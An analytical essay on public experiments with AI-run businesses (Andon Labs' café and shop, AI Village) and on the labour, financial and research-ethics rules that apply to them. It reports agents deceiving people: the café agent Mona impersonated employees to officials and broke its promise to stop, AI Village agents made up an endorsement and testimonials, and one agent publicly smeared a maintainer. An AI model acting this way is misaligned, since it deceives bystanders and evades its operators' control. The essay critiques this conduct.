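Andon Labs says that its Stockholm café has satisfied a regulator. At the Fortune conference in June 2026, Lukas Petersson said that Sweden's labour protection authorities had scrutinised the café, and Lichtenberg reports that it passed the inspection. Lichtenberg's article also lists "passing government labor inspections" among the things that AI agents now do. But Petersson is the only source for the story. Lichtenberg doesn't say when the inspection took place or what the inspectors examined, and the Swedish Work Environment Authority does not appear to have published its own account.

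Whether the result supports the critics depends on what the inspectors asked. About a week after the café opened, the barista Kajetan Grzelczak told AFP that his pay was good but complained of the night-time messages, forgotten leave requests and requests for money, as TVN's *Estocolmo experimenta con una cafetería completamente dirigida por IA* reports in Spanish. If the inspectors heard all this and asked for no changes, they would seem accustomed to AI managers. But Petersson could truthfully have described the visit as a pass even if they only checked the oven and formed no opinion of the manager.

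The authority's records might settle the question, because it keeps a public register of its cases. An unrelated entry about a grill restaurant near Gävle, *Inspektion* (Swedish Work Environment Authority, 2026), lists the company, the workplace, the subject (work equipment) and documents in the file. Swedish law also lets anyone request most official documents, so a reporter could ask for the café's file.

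Some officials who dealt with the café may not have known that its manager, Mona, was an AI agent. The Czech business daily e15 reports in *Netradiční kavárna, kterou řídí umělá inteligence* that Mona sometimes posed as a human employee when writing to authorities because it judged that its requests would then be more likely to succeed. Officials who mistake an agent for a person don't get used to dealing with agents. If Mona's explanation was accurate, it expected officials to be warier of software than of people.

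### Friendly columns and automatic incident reports

American officials got a gentler introduction to Mona from Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026), a light column in a trade publication about government technology. The columnist calls the agent "she", jokes that it has become a busybody since Andon Labs replaced Google's model with one from OpenAI, and ends by hoping for cinnamon buns on the next visit. Critics worry about this tone, which here reached people who may buy software for government offices.

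The column also reports that the café had lost almost 94 percent of its starting money in under three months. Mona had booked an event for 150 people without telling the staff and had arranged a 5 a.m. delivery to a locked door.

The publication returned to the subject in November. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café now records fewer than 10 purchases on most days, compared with 50 to 80 customers a day in its first week. On many days, the fees for running the model match or exceed the café's revenue. An official who read both articles might like Mona but would have little reason to want an AI manager in their own office.

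The OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards gives a harsher picture. Software classed all three of its entries on Andon Labs' businesses as incidents, meaning events in which an AI system has caused harm, rather than hazards, in which it could. Software also writes the summaries, which are labeled "AI generated" and don't represent the OECD's official views.

The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) covers the San Francisco shop's first days. It lists Luna's false statements, its monitoring of the staff and its attempt to hire someone in Afghanistan, and records harm to rights, property and reputation. The entry links to three news items from 11 April 2026, but two have the same headline and may be the same story.

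The other two entries show how little people check the labels. The summary in the OECD entry on the café ends by saying that no direct harm has yet occurred, but the explanation below it classes the café as an incident because it has violated labour rights. The entry on the August dismissal acknowledges that people took part in the final decision, but it counts the shop's financial loss as the harm, not the worker's lost job.

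These labels are not an official judgment. If they influence anyone, they probably encourage caution, since a policy adviser who searches the monitor will find the shops in a list of harms.

### California's two bills

California is the best place to test the fifth claim because Andon Market is in San Francisco and the state's lawmakers spent nearly two years debating the use of software to fire people.

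Mondaq's *Robo Boss Rejection* (2025) dates the first bill, SB 7, to December 2024, a few months before Claudius began selling drinks. The bill, written by Senator Jerry McNerney and known as the No Robo Bosses Act, would have barred employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire workers. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026) explains that it also covered hiring, evaluations, promotions and job assignments, and protected independent contractors as well as employees. In most cases, employers would have had to notify workers before using such software.

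California's Senate passed SB 7, the No Robo Bosses Act, by 28 votes to 9, and the Assembly passed it by 45 to 17, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *CA Legislature OKs McNerney’s No Robo Bosses Act*. But Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 13 October 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025).

The veto left California without this safeguard for another year. It came less than four months after Anthropic first described Project Vend, so the timing fits the critics' prediction, but Newsom's reasons don't. *California Governor Vetoes No Robo Bosses Act*, a summary by the law firm Fisher Phillips, reports that he acknowledged the growing risks of such tools but found the bill too broad, partly a repeat of existing rules and possibly harmful to California businesses. A state that competes for employers would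 have reason to worry about harming businesses even without Project Vend.

He also objected that the bill treated high-risk and low-risk software alike. The same firm's *California Governor Vetoes "No Robo Bosses Act"* (2025) explains this objection using an AI system for disciplining workers as its example of a high-risk tool. Someone who had come to see AI bosses as ordinary would be unlikely to classify that system as high-risk.

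McNerney tried again with SB 947, which he introduced on 2 February 2026, two months before Andon Market opened, according to LegiScan's *CA SB947* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *California SB 947 ("No Robo Bosses Act")* (2026) describes the bill as a response to the veto. The state's federation of labour unions sponsored it. Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, after lawmakers had cut it down considerably. The table compares the 26 March version, analysed in the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 947* (2026), with the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026).

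| | Version of 26 March 2026 | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees and independent contractors | Employees |
| When a person must check | Whenever software assists a decision to discipline, dismiss or cut off a worker | Only when the employer "primarily relies" on software to discipline or dismiss |
| What the checker must do | Carry out an independent investigation | Corroborate the decision, if necessary from the same data |
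| What the worker can see | A copy of their own data from the last 12 months | A description of their own data |
| Predicting behaviour | Banned in general | Banned as a way to punish workers for using their legal rights |
| Who can sue | Workers, the labour commissioner and public prosecutors | The labour commissioner and public prosecutors |

All of these changes weakened the bill. The committee's analysis documents opposition from the California Chamber of Commerce, Uber, grocers, landlords, counties and cities, among others. That is a more ordinary cause than publicity about Andon Market, which was in the news for most of the period in which lawmakers made the changes. The state's manufacturers argued that a company could manage a human investigation of one decision in a small workforce, but not if it had thousands of workers and software that routinely flagged poor attendance. The Chamber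 worried about lawsuits and about losing tools that detect fraud.

McNerney then agreed to limit human review to cases where an employer primarily relies on software. In the passages the committee quotes, opponents cite cost and inconvenience but do not argue that AI managers have been shown to work well.

### Whether the dismissal influenced the law

Andon Labs announced the dismissal in mid-August 2026, and the Assembly passed SB 947, a bill against robot bosses, on 30 August. The case gave the bill's supporters an example from their own state, with published logs.

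*Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026), McNerney's press release of 31 August, mentions more than 550 "bossware" products for managing workers and cases in which people lost their jobs by mistake, but not Luna. The Luna story may not have suited his purpose because the employee had been late for most of their shifts and people had reviewed the decision, which is roughly what the bill requires. Another lawmaker may have raised it in debate or in private.

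Supporters already had other examples, most of them older than the shop. In its analysis for a hearing on 20 April 2026, when Andon Market was already open, the Senate committee cited a 2018 BBC article about Diallo, the contractor whose managers could not overrule an automatic dismissal. His managers took three weeks to find the cause, and he lost three weeks' pay. The committee also described software that scores job applicants on their tone of voice, and an app that may offer two nurses different pay for the same hours at the same hospital.

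The union federation cited a 2025 survey by the website ResumeBuilder, in which 60 percent of managers used AI for critical decisions about workers. A fifth of those, or about 12 percent of all the managers surveyed, let it make final decisions without human input. Whatever its quality, the survey describes decisions that employers make in private, and the unions wanted rules for those.

There are other possible explanations for the signing. Engadget's *California's new law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers* suggests that complaints by Meta employees played a part. They said biased AI tools had disproportionately chosen employees who had taken medical leave when selecting people for layoffs. Newsom himself spoke of "the absence of federal leadership". A day earlier, President Trump had announced a voluntary agreement under which technology companies would police themselves.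 CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* notes that Newsom would not say whether he will run for president, and a possible candidate gains from a visible contrast with Washington. TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) reports that he signed at least 13 AI bills as one package.

The votes aren't evidence of the shop's influence either. The second bill won 53 votes in the Assembly, eight more than the first, and 28 in the Senate, the same as the first. It was narrower, so it would probably have gained votes even without the shop.

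The law still counts modestly against the fifth claim. After more than a year of publicity about AI shopkeepers, California required human review in cases where it previously had not, and nothing suggests that lawmakers had come to see AI bosses as normal. The new rule can't be credited to Andon Labs, because McNerney was pursuing it before the company opened its shop. Critics could reply that lawmakers would have passed a stronger version without the experiments. To support that, they would need to find a legislator or lobbyist who cited one of the shops as a reason for a weaker law.

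### What the law would have meant for Luna

SB 947 takes effect on 1 July 2027. (National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives 1 January, the date for a related law on mass layoffs.) SB 947 did not apply to the dismissal at Andon Market, but the case helps show how the rules work and where they are weak.

The law covers software that uses techniques such as machine learning to produce a score, recommendation or other simple output that assists or replaces human judgment and materially affects people. Luna's recommendation to dismiss the employee fits that description. An employer may not rely solely on such an output to discipline or fire someone. Andon Labs would have complied, because its staff reviewed the recommendation before carrying it out.

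Stricter duties apply if the employer relies "primarily" on the software. A person must then corroborate the decision, and the employer must drop the recommendation if that person can't confirm it or finds it misleading. National Law Review gives the example of software that flags an employee as often absent even though the employee's file shows protected leave. TechRadar reports that reviewers must bring their own evidence, but the final text also lets them consult the data the software used. That would have been easy at Andon Market, which had a record of when the employee clocked in.

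The employer must also tell the worker in writing that it relied primarily on software, that a person corroborated the result, and whom to contact with questions. Workers can ask for a description of the data about them that the software used. The law defines this data as any information relating to an employee, so the description might have had to include what Andon Labs staff told Luna, such as that formal talks had already taken place.

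All of this depends on the word "primarily", which lawmakers did not define. Andon Labs could argue that its staff made the decision because they steered Luna from a warning to dismissal. If a court agreed, the company would not owe the employee written notice or a description of the data. A manager who steers an agent toward the answer they want could therefore leave the worker with fewer rights than a manager who accepts the agent's recommendation.

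In a lawsuit, however, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the software or that it followed the rules. Andon Labs' announcement, which credited the firing to an AI boss, would make the first harder to prove. From July 2027, companies in California will have a legal reason not to exaggerate how independent their agents are.

The penalty is only $500 per violation, about two days' rent at Andon Market, but the labour commissioner and prosecutors can also seek damages in court. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) shows that earlier drafts would have let workers sue for themselves.

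These review rules don't cover most of Luna's other powers, so a person does not have to check its job interviews, the wages it sets or its use of the shop's cameras. The vetoed 2025 bill would have covered hiring. Employers are still responsible if their software breaks existing labour law. Luna once approved a rota with seven working days in a row, which could have put Andon Labs in breach of two laws if it had not paid any extra wages it owed.

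### The EU's postponed duties

The café in Stockholm comes under the EU's AI Act of 2024. The Act classes AI as high-risk if employers use it to recruit people, decide on promotions and dismissals, assign tasks on the basis of someone's behaviour or traits, or monitor performance. From 2 December 2027, employers that use such systems must have a competent person oversee them, keep their logs for at least six months, and tell workers and their representatives before using them. The EU postponed these duties from 2 August 2026.

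The European Commission proposed the sixteen-month delay in November 2025, about five months before the café opened, and explained that the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready. That July, dozens of European companies, including Airbus and ASML, had publicly asked for a two-year pause. Project Vend was public by then. The delay looks like the relaxation that critics predict, and it came in the same year as two widely reported AI-run businesses, but the late standards and the lobbying are enough to explain it.

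The café does benefit, at least on paper. Nextgov/FCW reports that about 30 people applied to be a barista, and that Mona passed over candidates with doctorates for someone with four years' experience making coffee. The Act classes choosing among job applicants as a high-risk use.

The café might have avoided the duties even under the original timetable, because the Act generally exempts systems already in use on the starting date unless their design is significantly changed. Andon Labs has replaced the model behind Mona at least once. After the first change, Grzelczak noticed that Mona began counting stock down to the box and asking whether anyone had tried to sell a table more buns. If Andon Labs replaces the model again after December 2027, regulators may have to decide whether that counts as a significant design change.

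The café already met part of one postponed duty by stating in the first line of Mona's job advert that an AI was doing the hiring. The advert appeared on 1 April, and Grzelczak told AFP that he took it for a joke.

### Agents that pay or trade

Financial regulators started from stricter rules than labour regulators. Banks and brokers are responsible for what their software does with customers' money. EU payment law generally requires two proofs of identity before a customer pays online, such as a password and a phone. If officials exempted AI agents from that check and cited a successful experiment as the reason, critics would have a clear example of the normalization they fear.

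Authorities' warnings since 2025 have mostly pointed toward more control. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for risks to the whole financial system, warned that trading models might learn that they profit from market stress and then act to make it more likely. Alpha Arena began six months later. In December 2025, a few weeks after the contest's first season, the American brokerage regulator FINRA named agents that act without human validation and approval as a risk for firms to consider. It also warned that agents might go beyond what the user intended, and that firms may find it hard to trace how an agent reached a decision.

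FINRA did not need the Alpha Arena contest to arrive at its December warning, though the contest could in principle have influenced it. Brokers already have to supervise their staff and keep records of what they do, and an agent that trades by itself makes both harder. It would also be strange for a regulator to cite Alpha Arena as reassurance, because most of the models lost money.

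## Effects on people who did not agree to take part

Officials may regulate agents, but they can also be bystanders, meaning people affected by an experiment who did not agree to take part in it. When Mona, the agent that runs Andon Labs' Stockholm café, applied to the police for permission to put tables outside, the police had to process the application like any other, although nobody had asked them to join an experiment. Since 2025 the bystanders have also included charity workers, game journalists, well-known programmers and wholesalers.

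### How answering an agent could normalize it

Most people answer business messages because it is their job. A wholesaler confirms an agent's order, and an official sends back an agent's incomplete form, just as they would for a human, and so they treat the agent as a party to deal with. If such messages keep coming, the company or office may write a procedure for them, which commercial agents can then use too. None of this requires anyone to like the arrangement or read about it in the news, so people's behavior can change before they approve of it.

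An experiment can change a person's view of agents only if that person knows an agent is involved, and some officials who heard from Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, may not have known. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona emailed the alcohol licensing department under employees' names. tportal's *Kafićem u Stockholmu upravlja AI*, a Croatian article, adds that Mona promised to stop after a warning but soon wrote again under another colleague's name.

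People who know they are dealing with an AI can still be unsure how to behave. In September 2026 Jonas Kgomo, who writes about technology, got an email from an agent offering to write him a memo about his publishing tool. The message said that it came from an AI, but Kgomo writes in *When the Senders Are Machines* that he still didn't know which social convention applied or who would be responsible if he answered. The investor Tomasz Tunguz has noticed a convention forming. In *Is This Tomasz's Agent?* (2026), he describes emails that greet him "or Tomasz's agent", and he thinks the polite assumption is now that a machine will answer. He wrote that in March, before either Andon Labs shop had opened, and his example comes from ordinary business email.

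Mona's choice of suppliers suggests another way that agents could weaken safeguards, as the critics' fifth claim predicts, even if nobody came to find agents acceptable. Many Swedish companies and authorities ask customers to identify themselves with BankID, a digital identity that Mona could not use. tportal reports that Mona therefore chose suppliers that didn't ask for it. Mona signed a three-year electricity contract with Vattenfall without comparing prices, and arranged the internet connection with Bahnhof by email. One café's electricity contract will not change how a utility checks its customers, but if thousands of agents chose whichever company checked least, companies would have a reason to drop their checks.

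### AI Village's emails

The agents in Sage's AI Village have written to far more strangers than Mona has. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* is Sage's own account of two weeks in autumn 2025. Given the goal of reducing global poverty, one agent built a benefits eligibility checker, and several Claude agents emailed charities to promote it. For a later goal, agents built a daily puzzle game and pitched it to game journalists and podcast hosts.

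The Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails in those two weeks, and most contained factual errors. They had also invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone. (Sage's article originally said that the agents "sent" about 300, in the version that Willison quotes.)

The only charity to reply was Heifer International, which works on hunger and poverty, and two people there each sent a refusal. One agent inferred from the polite refusals that Heifer had reviewed the tool, and told the other agents that this was "social proof". The claim grew over dozens of emails until one agent wrote that Heifer had validated the tool and was deploying it around the world. Another told the charity GiveDirectly that Heifer had tested how fast the tool loaded, though an agent had run that test. In emails about the puzzle game, agents invented teachers who used it in class and made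 up testimonials from them.

The agents took up the time of two Heifer employees, who wrote refusals, and also harmed Heifer by using its name for an endorsement it had declined to give. Tekofsky examines whether the models were lying and calls some of the examples "hilarious", but does not mention anyone sending a correction to the people who received the false claims.

At Christmas, Sage gave the agents the goal of doing random acts of kindness. Willison used the project's public records to reconstruct what happened next. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 chose programmers to thank. It found their addresses on the code-sharing site GitHub, where adding ".patch" to the web address of a code change reveals the author's email. At 10:14 it wrote to Anders Hejlsberg, at 10:28 to Guido van Rossum, who created the Python language, and at 10:43 to Rob Pike, who co-created the Go language and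 the text encoding UTF-8.

Pike wrote on Bluesky that he couldn't remember the last time he was so angry. Much of his anger was about the AI industry as a whole, including its spending and its effect on the planet. A notice at the end of the email identified the sender as an AI system, so nobody had tried to fool him. The notice also warned that the project publishes all conversations with the agent by default, so recipients who replied to complain could have found their complaints on the project's website.

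Rob Pike was one of many recipients. On its site, which *Slashdot* quoted in *Rob Pike Angered by 'AI Slop' Spam Sent By Agent Experiment*, AI Village admitted that its agents had sent hundreds of such emails before people complained that they were spam. The agents then wrote long documents about consent and built a platform where people could request an act of kindness, which the site says "nobody asked for".

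Pike had done something similar himself. Language Log's *From Mark V. Shaney to AI Village, and beyond* (2026) recalls that in the 1980s he designed a program that posted computer-generated text to a discussion group for single people under the name Mark V. Shaney, a pun on the statistical method behind it. Many readers thought Shaney was a real person. Like Pike in 2025, they had not agreed to take part, but he had been told that the writer was a machine and they had not.

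The Christmas emails are evidence against the critics' claim that public experiments normalize AI agents. Receiving one made Pike a very public opponent, and Sage's director, Adam Binksmith, said that people had reacted more negatively than his team predicted. Most recipients said nothing in public, though, and they may have been indifferent or deleted the email unread.

### Willison's objection and the operators' answers

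Simon Willison's main objection is that the agents sent unsolicited email to real people without any human review. He expects agents to make errors, but even a flawless thank-you note would trouble him, because he thinks the decision to take up a stranger's time must remain with a human.

In *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (May 2026), Willison extended the argument to Mona, whose behaviour seemed to him "a whole lot worse". After making a mistake with an order, Mona often sent several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to cancel or change the order. It applied for outdoor seating with a sketch it had generated of a street it had never seen, and the police returned the application for revision. Willison concluded that operators should keep people in the loop for outbound actions that affect others.

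The suppliers could protect themselves, since a business can charge for late changes or drop a bad customer. PYMNTS reports that Mona placed ten orders with one supplier of disposable goods in 48 hours and wasted $106 on delivery fees, which the café paid. The police can't turn away a tiresome applicant as easily. But people also submit drawings that need correcting, and Mona eventually got its permit.

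Binksmith replied to Willison that the agents had not emailed many people until recently, so his team had not really worked out what to do about it. He thought the emails had wasted very little time. The agents have email accounts because Sage wants to see how well they do real tasks, such as organising an event, which require contact with the outside world. Sage had now changed the agents' instructions to forbid unsolicited email, and he admitted that it should probably have done so when the agents were writing to charities. emailexpert, a site about the email industry, says in *When AI Kindness Feels Like Spam* that it confirmed the change by reviewing what the agents did afterwards.

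Andon Labs defends its café on similar grounds. Republic World's *Human Barista, AI Boss?* quotes Hanna Petersson, a member of Andon Labs' technical staff, as saying that the company wants to find out which ethical questions arise when an AI employs people and runs a business. The article also reports that in an earlier simulation of a vending business, an agent lied to suppliers about competitors' prices. Andon Labs therefore had reason to expect some dishonesty before it connected an agent to real suppliers, although Mona first ran on a different company's model. The protections that Fortune lists, such as guaranteed pay, cover employees but not wholesalers or officials.

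Binksmith is right that the emails took little time to deal with. Even if all 300 of the autumn emails had reached someone and each had taken two minutes, the total would have been ten hours. But every sender can say the same about their own emails. iLands, a commercial platform that opened in July 2026, lets users create agents that can contact people, trade and earn money. Mint's *AI bots are flooding researchers with requests for data, money and collaboration* (2026) reports that iLands showed more than 81,000 active agents in late September. If each sent one email a day that took 30 seconds to read and delete, recipients would spend 675 hours a day on them.

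Some people already get many emails from AI agents. Jeff Sebo, a New York University researcher who studies AI consciousness and ethics, told *Nature* that he had received more than 50 in one week, according to Mint. Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026) describes half a dozen in two days, from agents offering to do the writer's research because they needed money to keep running. Koebler (2026), in *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide*, reports on agents that perform useless tasks and then beg for money.

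There is no evidence that iLands took its idea from AI Village, and the practice of sending such email has other sources. *Laying it on thick* (Sloan, 2026) describes a sharp rise in emails from people who ask an AI to find 500 writers and promote a project to each. A person decides to start each of these campaigns, so requiring a human decision to make contact would not necessarily stop them. Stopping them would require a person to approve each message and to care whether the recipient wants it.

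Bystanders' reputations can also suffer. AI Weirdness, a blog about the failings of AI, recounts the case of Scott Shambaugh, who maintains an open-source software project that doesn't accept AI-written code. He blocked an agent that had submitted some, and the agent published a post calling him a prejudiced gatekeeper. Six days later, someone claiming to be its operator came forward and denied telling it to attack him. Shambaugh worries that a future employer's AI will find the post and treat it as true. The blog argues that calling the release of such an agent a "social experiment" does not excuse it.

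### Whether human approval would spoil the experiments

If a person had had to approve every message to an outsider, Sage would still have learned nearly everything it reported about the autumn emails. The agents would have written the same drafts, including the invented teachers, and Sage could have counted the errors before anyone received them. The first email to Heifer might have passed review, and the agents would still have misread the refusals, but their later emails claiming Heifer's support would not have been sent. Sage would have lost only the recipients' reactions, which hardly feature in its article, and most of the emails went to addresses that did not exist.

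Approving each email takes the operator's time. At Christmas, Opus 4.5 sent a thank-you note about every 15 minutes. AI Village had grown to about ten agents, according to Hawking's *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent’s Unsolicited ‘Act of Kindness’*. At that pace, ten agents would have sent 40 emails an hour, and a reviewer spending a minute on each would have been busy for 40 minutes of every hour. That would be tedious but possible, and it would shift the burden from the recipients to the people who chose to run the experiment.

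Enforcing the rule is harder. Willison first thought Sage should have switched off the agents' email accounts, then realised that agents with a computer and a browser could register for a free account elsewhere. Sage therefore has to rely partly on an instruction, which the agents may ignore, as Mona did when it kept writing under employees' names.

The café ran under a partial approval rule that nobody had designed. According to tportal, Mona had to ask people for help when it could not avoid BankID, as in registering the business and filing taxes. The café still opened, and Andon Labs learned something about the agent from this workaround that it could not have learned if Mona had been able to do everything itself.

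The strongest argument against having a person approve every message is that it interferes with trials that measure how long an agent can work without help, which was Anthropic's reason for Project Vend. Refusing a bad order helps the agent by teaching it something or saving it from a loss. In the first phase, Anthropic avoided this problem by having Andon Labs staff play the wholesaler, so the agent could write whatever it liked without its messages reaching anyone outside the experiment. Operators could also recruit real wholesalers who agree in advance to deal with an agent, and let it order from them freely.

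Recruited wholesalers might be more patient with the agent than ordinary ones, or they might try to trick it, as the *Wall Street Journal*'s reporters did. An operator who wants to know how unsuspecting businesses treat an agent therefore can't rely on volunteers. But testing the agent on businesses without their knowledge is a study of those businesses and the people in them, and researchers who study people have rules about consent.

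### Consent, debriefing and whom the rules bind

The main American rules on research with people, known as the Common Rule, normally require informed consent. An ethics board may waive it if the study meets several conditions:

- The research involves no more than minimal risk, meaning no more harm or discomfort than people ordinarily meet in daily life or routine examinations.
- The researchers could not practicably do the research without the waiver.
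- If the research uses identifiable private information, the researchers could not practicably do it without the identifying details.
- The waiver will not harm the participants' rights and welfare.
- Whenever appropriate, the researchers give participants more information afterwards.

The last condition is a form of debriefing. The American Psychological Association's ethics code is more specific, requiring psychologists who deceive participants to explain the deception as early as feasible, and no later than the end of data collection, and to let participants withdraw their data.

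The Christmas emails would probably meet the condition on minimal risk, since unwanted email is part of daily life. They would be less likely to meet the one on practicability, because Sage could have watched its agents write thank-you notes to volunteers instead. The autumn emails would be harder to justify under the condition on rights and welfare because of what the agents claimed about Heifer, and their recipients would also need a debriefing on which claims were false.

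A board might never reach those questions, however. Under the Common Rule, a human subject is a living person about whom a researcher obtains information, for instance by interacting with them. Sage was studying its agents, so a board could conclude that the people who received the emails were not subjects. In a similar case in 2021, researchers at Princeton University emailed websites under invented names to ask how they handled requests about personal data. The university's board decided that the study was not research on human subjects because it was about websites. Some of the websites' owners took the emails for legal threats and consulted lawyers, and the lead researcher apologised.

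The Common Rule covers research on people that the US government conducts or funds, and many universities apply it to their other research as well. A company or nonprofit spending its own money usually doesn't have to follow it, although Maryland extends the federal rules to all human research in the state. In 2014 Facebook published a study in which it had altered the news feeds of 689,003 users to see whether this affected their moods. The journal later published a note of concern, but acknowledged that a private company did not have to follow the Common Rule.

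Sweden's law on ethical review applies to companies, but it covers only certain kinds of research, such as studies that use sensitive personal data, aim to affect people physically or mentally, or carry an obvious risk of harm. Ordering too many napkins from a wholesaler almost certainly falls outside it. The EU's AI Act requires informed consent from people who take part in certain real-world tests of high-risk systems. This requirement might cover the café's job applicants, since choosing among applicants is a high-risk use, but not its suppliers.

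### The Zurich study on Reddit

University researchers can also go badly wrong, as a dispute at the University of Zurich showed. For about four months ending in early 2025, researchers there used several accounts to post more than 1,700 AI-written comments on Change My View, a Reddit forum where members post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. The researchers did not disclose that AI had written the comments. Some were written in the voices of invented people, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. For some comments, another model first guessed the age, gender and political views of the person the comment was meant to persuade, based on that person's earlier posts.

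After collecting their data, the researchers told the moderators about the study, and the moderators told the members in April 2025. The researchers defended the secrecy by saying that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible. In an early draft of their results, they claimed that the AI comments were several times as persuasive as human ones. The university's ethics committee had given them nonbinding advice to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules, which banned such comments. After the complaints, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the researchers decided not to publish. Reddit's chief lawyer condemned the study and announced legal demands. The university said that its committee would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities beforehand.

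The researchers also said they read every comment before posting it to make sure none was harmful. The study therefore had the human approval that Willison wants for agents, but it deceived people more seriously than AI Village did. The researchers wanted the study to succeed, and they don't seem to have counted the deception as a harm. Approval protects bystanders only if the approver rejects messages that would help the experiment but be unfair to the recipient.

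Forum members had some recourse because the university had a committee and could discipline its staff. Pike could only complain in public. Sage listened, though it had no obligation to.

### What later trials changed

Agent experiments since Christmas 2025 have disclosed more than they have asked. The table covers contacts with people outside the operator's own staff.

| Trial | What outsiders could know | Did they agree beforehand? | Who approved each contact |
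|---|---|---|---|
| AI Village thank-you emails, December 2025 | A notice identified the sender as an AI | No | Nobody |
| Andon Café, from April 2026 | A screen informs customers; some officials got emails under employees' names | Suppliers and officials did not | People, where BankID was unavoidable |
| "Agent village" in California, June 2026 | Residents brought their own agents | Yes | Both residents, before they met |
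| One operator's money-making test, September 2026 | The email identified the sender as an AI agent | No | Nobody, according to the email |

Nova News describes a screen in the café that shows the accounts and explains the experiment. A supplier who deals with Mona, the AI manager, only by email would not see it. Visitors can miss it too, if Business Today (2026) is right that most don't know about the manager. The café did identify the AI in its job advert, whereas Luna in San Francisco did not always tell applicants that it was an AI.

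The agent in the money-making test emailed the security expert Bruce Schneier, who reproduces the message in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*. The agent explained that it had 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10. Its operator had forbidden it to borrow his or her identity, forge documents, or claim to be human if someone sincerely asked. The ban on borrowing an identity would have ruled out Mona's emails to the licensing department. But no rule required the agent to ask people before involving them, and Schneier learned that he was part of a test only by reading the email.

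The California trial went furthest. According to Huxiu's *AI替主人社交一个月，当了147次红娘* (2026), a Chinese account of the trial, 239 people in a temporary community each brought an agent for four weeks. The agents compared their owners' needs, found 9,688 possible connections and recommended 572 meetings. Both people accepted in 147 cases, about a quarter, so the operators learned something about the agents' judgment that they would not have learned if the agents had booked the meetings themselves. One account played several people on the shared forum, and some agents made up details in their introductions, but the people affected had agreed to take part.

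It is easy to get consent from a community of enthusiasts who each own an agent, but a café can hardly get the police to agree to take part in an experiment. It could still send them an accurate drawing, which any barista could have made by looking out of the window.

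## The reply that visible trials are safer than unannounced deployment

The operators defend their experiments by arguing that somebody is going to let agents run businesses anyway, and that the public is safer if the first attempts are small and take place where people can watch.

### Why the operators run them

Andon Labs made this case in the launch post for its San Francisco shop. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* dates the post to 9 April 2026, eight days after the shop opened. In the main passage, quoted in Blooloop's *Andon Market*, the company says it expects AI-run shops to arrive whatever it does, and that it would "rather be the ones running it first" while it monitors every interaction and measures how much autonomy an AI can responsibly hold.

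The founders also want people to notice the shop. In Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*, Lukas Petersson complains that most people think AIs are just chatbots, and he wants something real to point to. He hopes the shop will make the public think about AI employers now, while humans are still the only ones who can shape the answer. His co-founder Axel Backlund told NBC News that people should be able to form an opinion on whether this future is "something we even want", according to Moneywise's *‘It feels dystopian’*.

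The shop's checkout reflects this aim. Customers have to telephone Luna to pay, and Sources reports that the call has no technical purpose. Andon Labs wants people to experience buying from an AI. This gives critics strong evidence that the shop exists partly to acquaint the public with AI managers, although Backlund would add that people can get to know something and then reject it.

Anthropic's reasons for Project Vend are closer to a researcher's. It wanted to test how useful its models are when they work alone, but also had their dangers in mind. It warns that criminals could use a money-making agent to finance themselves, and that more capable AIs might have their own reasons to acquire resources without human oversight. Sage runs AI Village simply to see how well agents do real tasks.

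The reply has four premises: that companies will deploy agents with or without public trials, that public trials reveal faults that would stay hidden in unannounced deployment, that the stakes in the trials are small, and that the findings change what companies deploy.

### Whether agents are coming anyway

The premise is true in a weak sense, since companies and private users already deploy agents. The Next Web mentions an agent that removed a stranger from an Australian gym's waiting list because the booking system allowed it. Some readers doubt the story, but it is plausible.

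Andon Labs goes further in its launch post, predicting that humans will eventually be unable to stay in the loop, but the evidence for that is thin. In *AI Safety as a YC Startup*, Petersson writes that the chance of AGI (roughly, AI that matches people in most intellectual work) within five years is high enough to be worth acting on. He adds that he might believe this because he wants to be someone who believes it. That is a candid reason to prepare, but it does not support the claim in *Towards a happy future with AI employers*, an Andon Labs post on the forum LessWrong, that such a future "is inevitable".

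Governments can still decide some of this. From July 2027, for example, a new California law will prohibit shops from leaving dismissals to software alone. Senior figures at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also signed a statement asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The statement concerns AI that does AI research, which is far removed from shopkeeping, but the signatories evidently believe that people can influence the speed.

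Programmers who discussed the shop's launch online objected more bluntly. One wrote that people who don't want a particular future don't usually try to be the first to build it. They could instead work on a future they do want, or support those who are asking for regulation. Defenders can answer that someone who expects a flood is right to test the flood defences. But the test doesn't bring more water, whereas a working AI shop might bring more AI shops. Y Combinator's *Jobs at Andon Labs* says the company's work is to "iteratively launch and scale autonomous organizations". That fits poorly with the launch post, in which the company denied wanting a chain of shops, unless the company means scaling only for research.

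Claiming that a change is inevitable can also help bring it about. Suppose that ten rival café chains each prefer to keep human managers as long as at least half of their rivals do. If each chain expects eight of its nine rivals to keep them, all ten keep them. If confident forecasts lead each chain to expect that only two rivals will, all ten switch to agents, and the forecast comes true even though no chain's preferences have changed.

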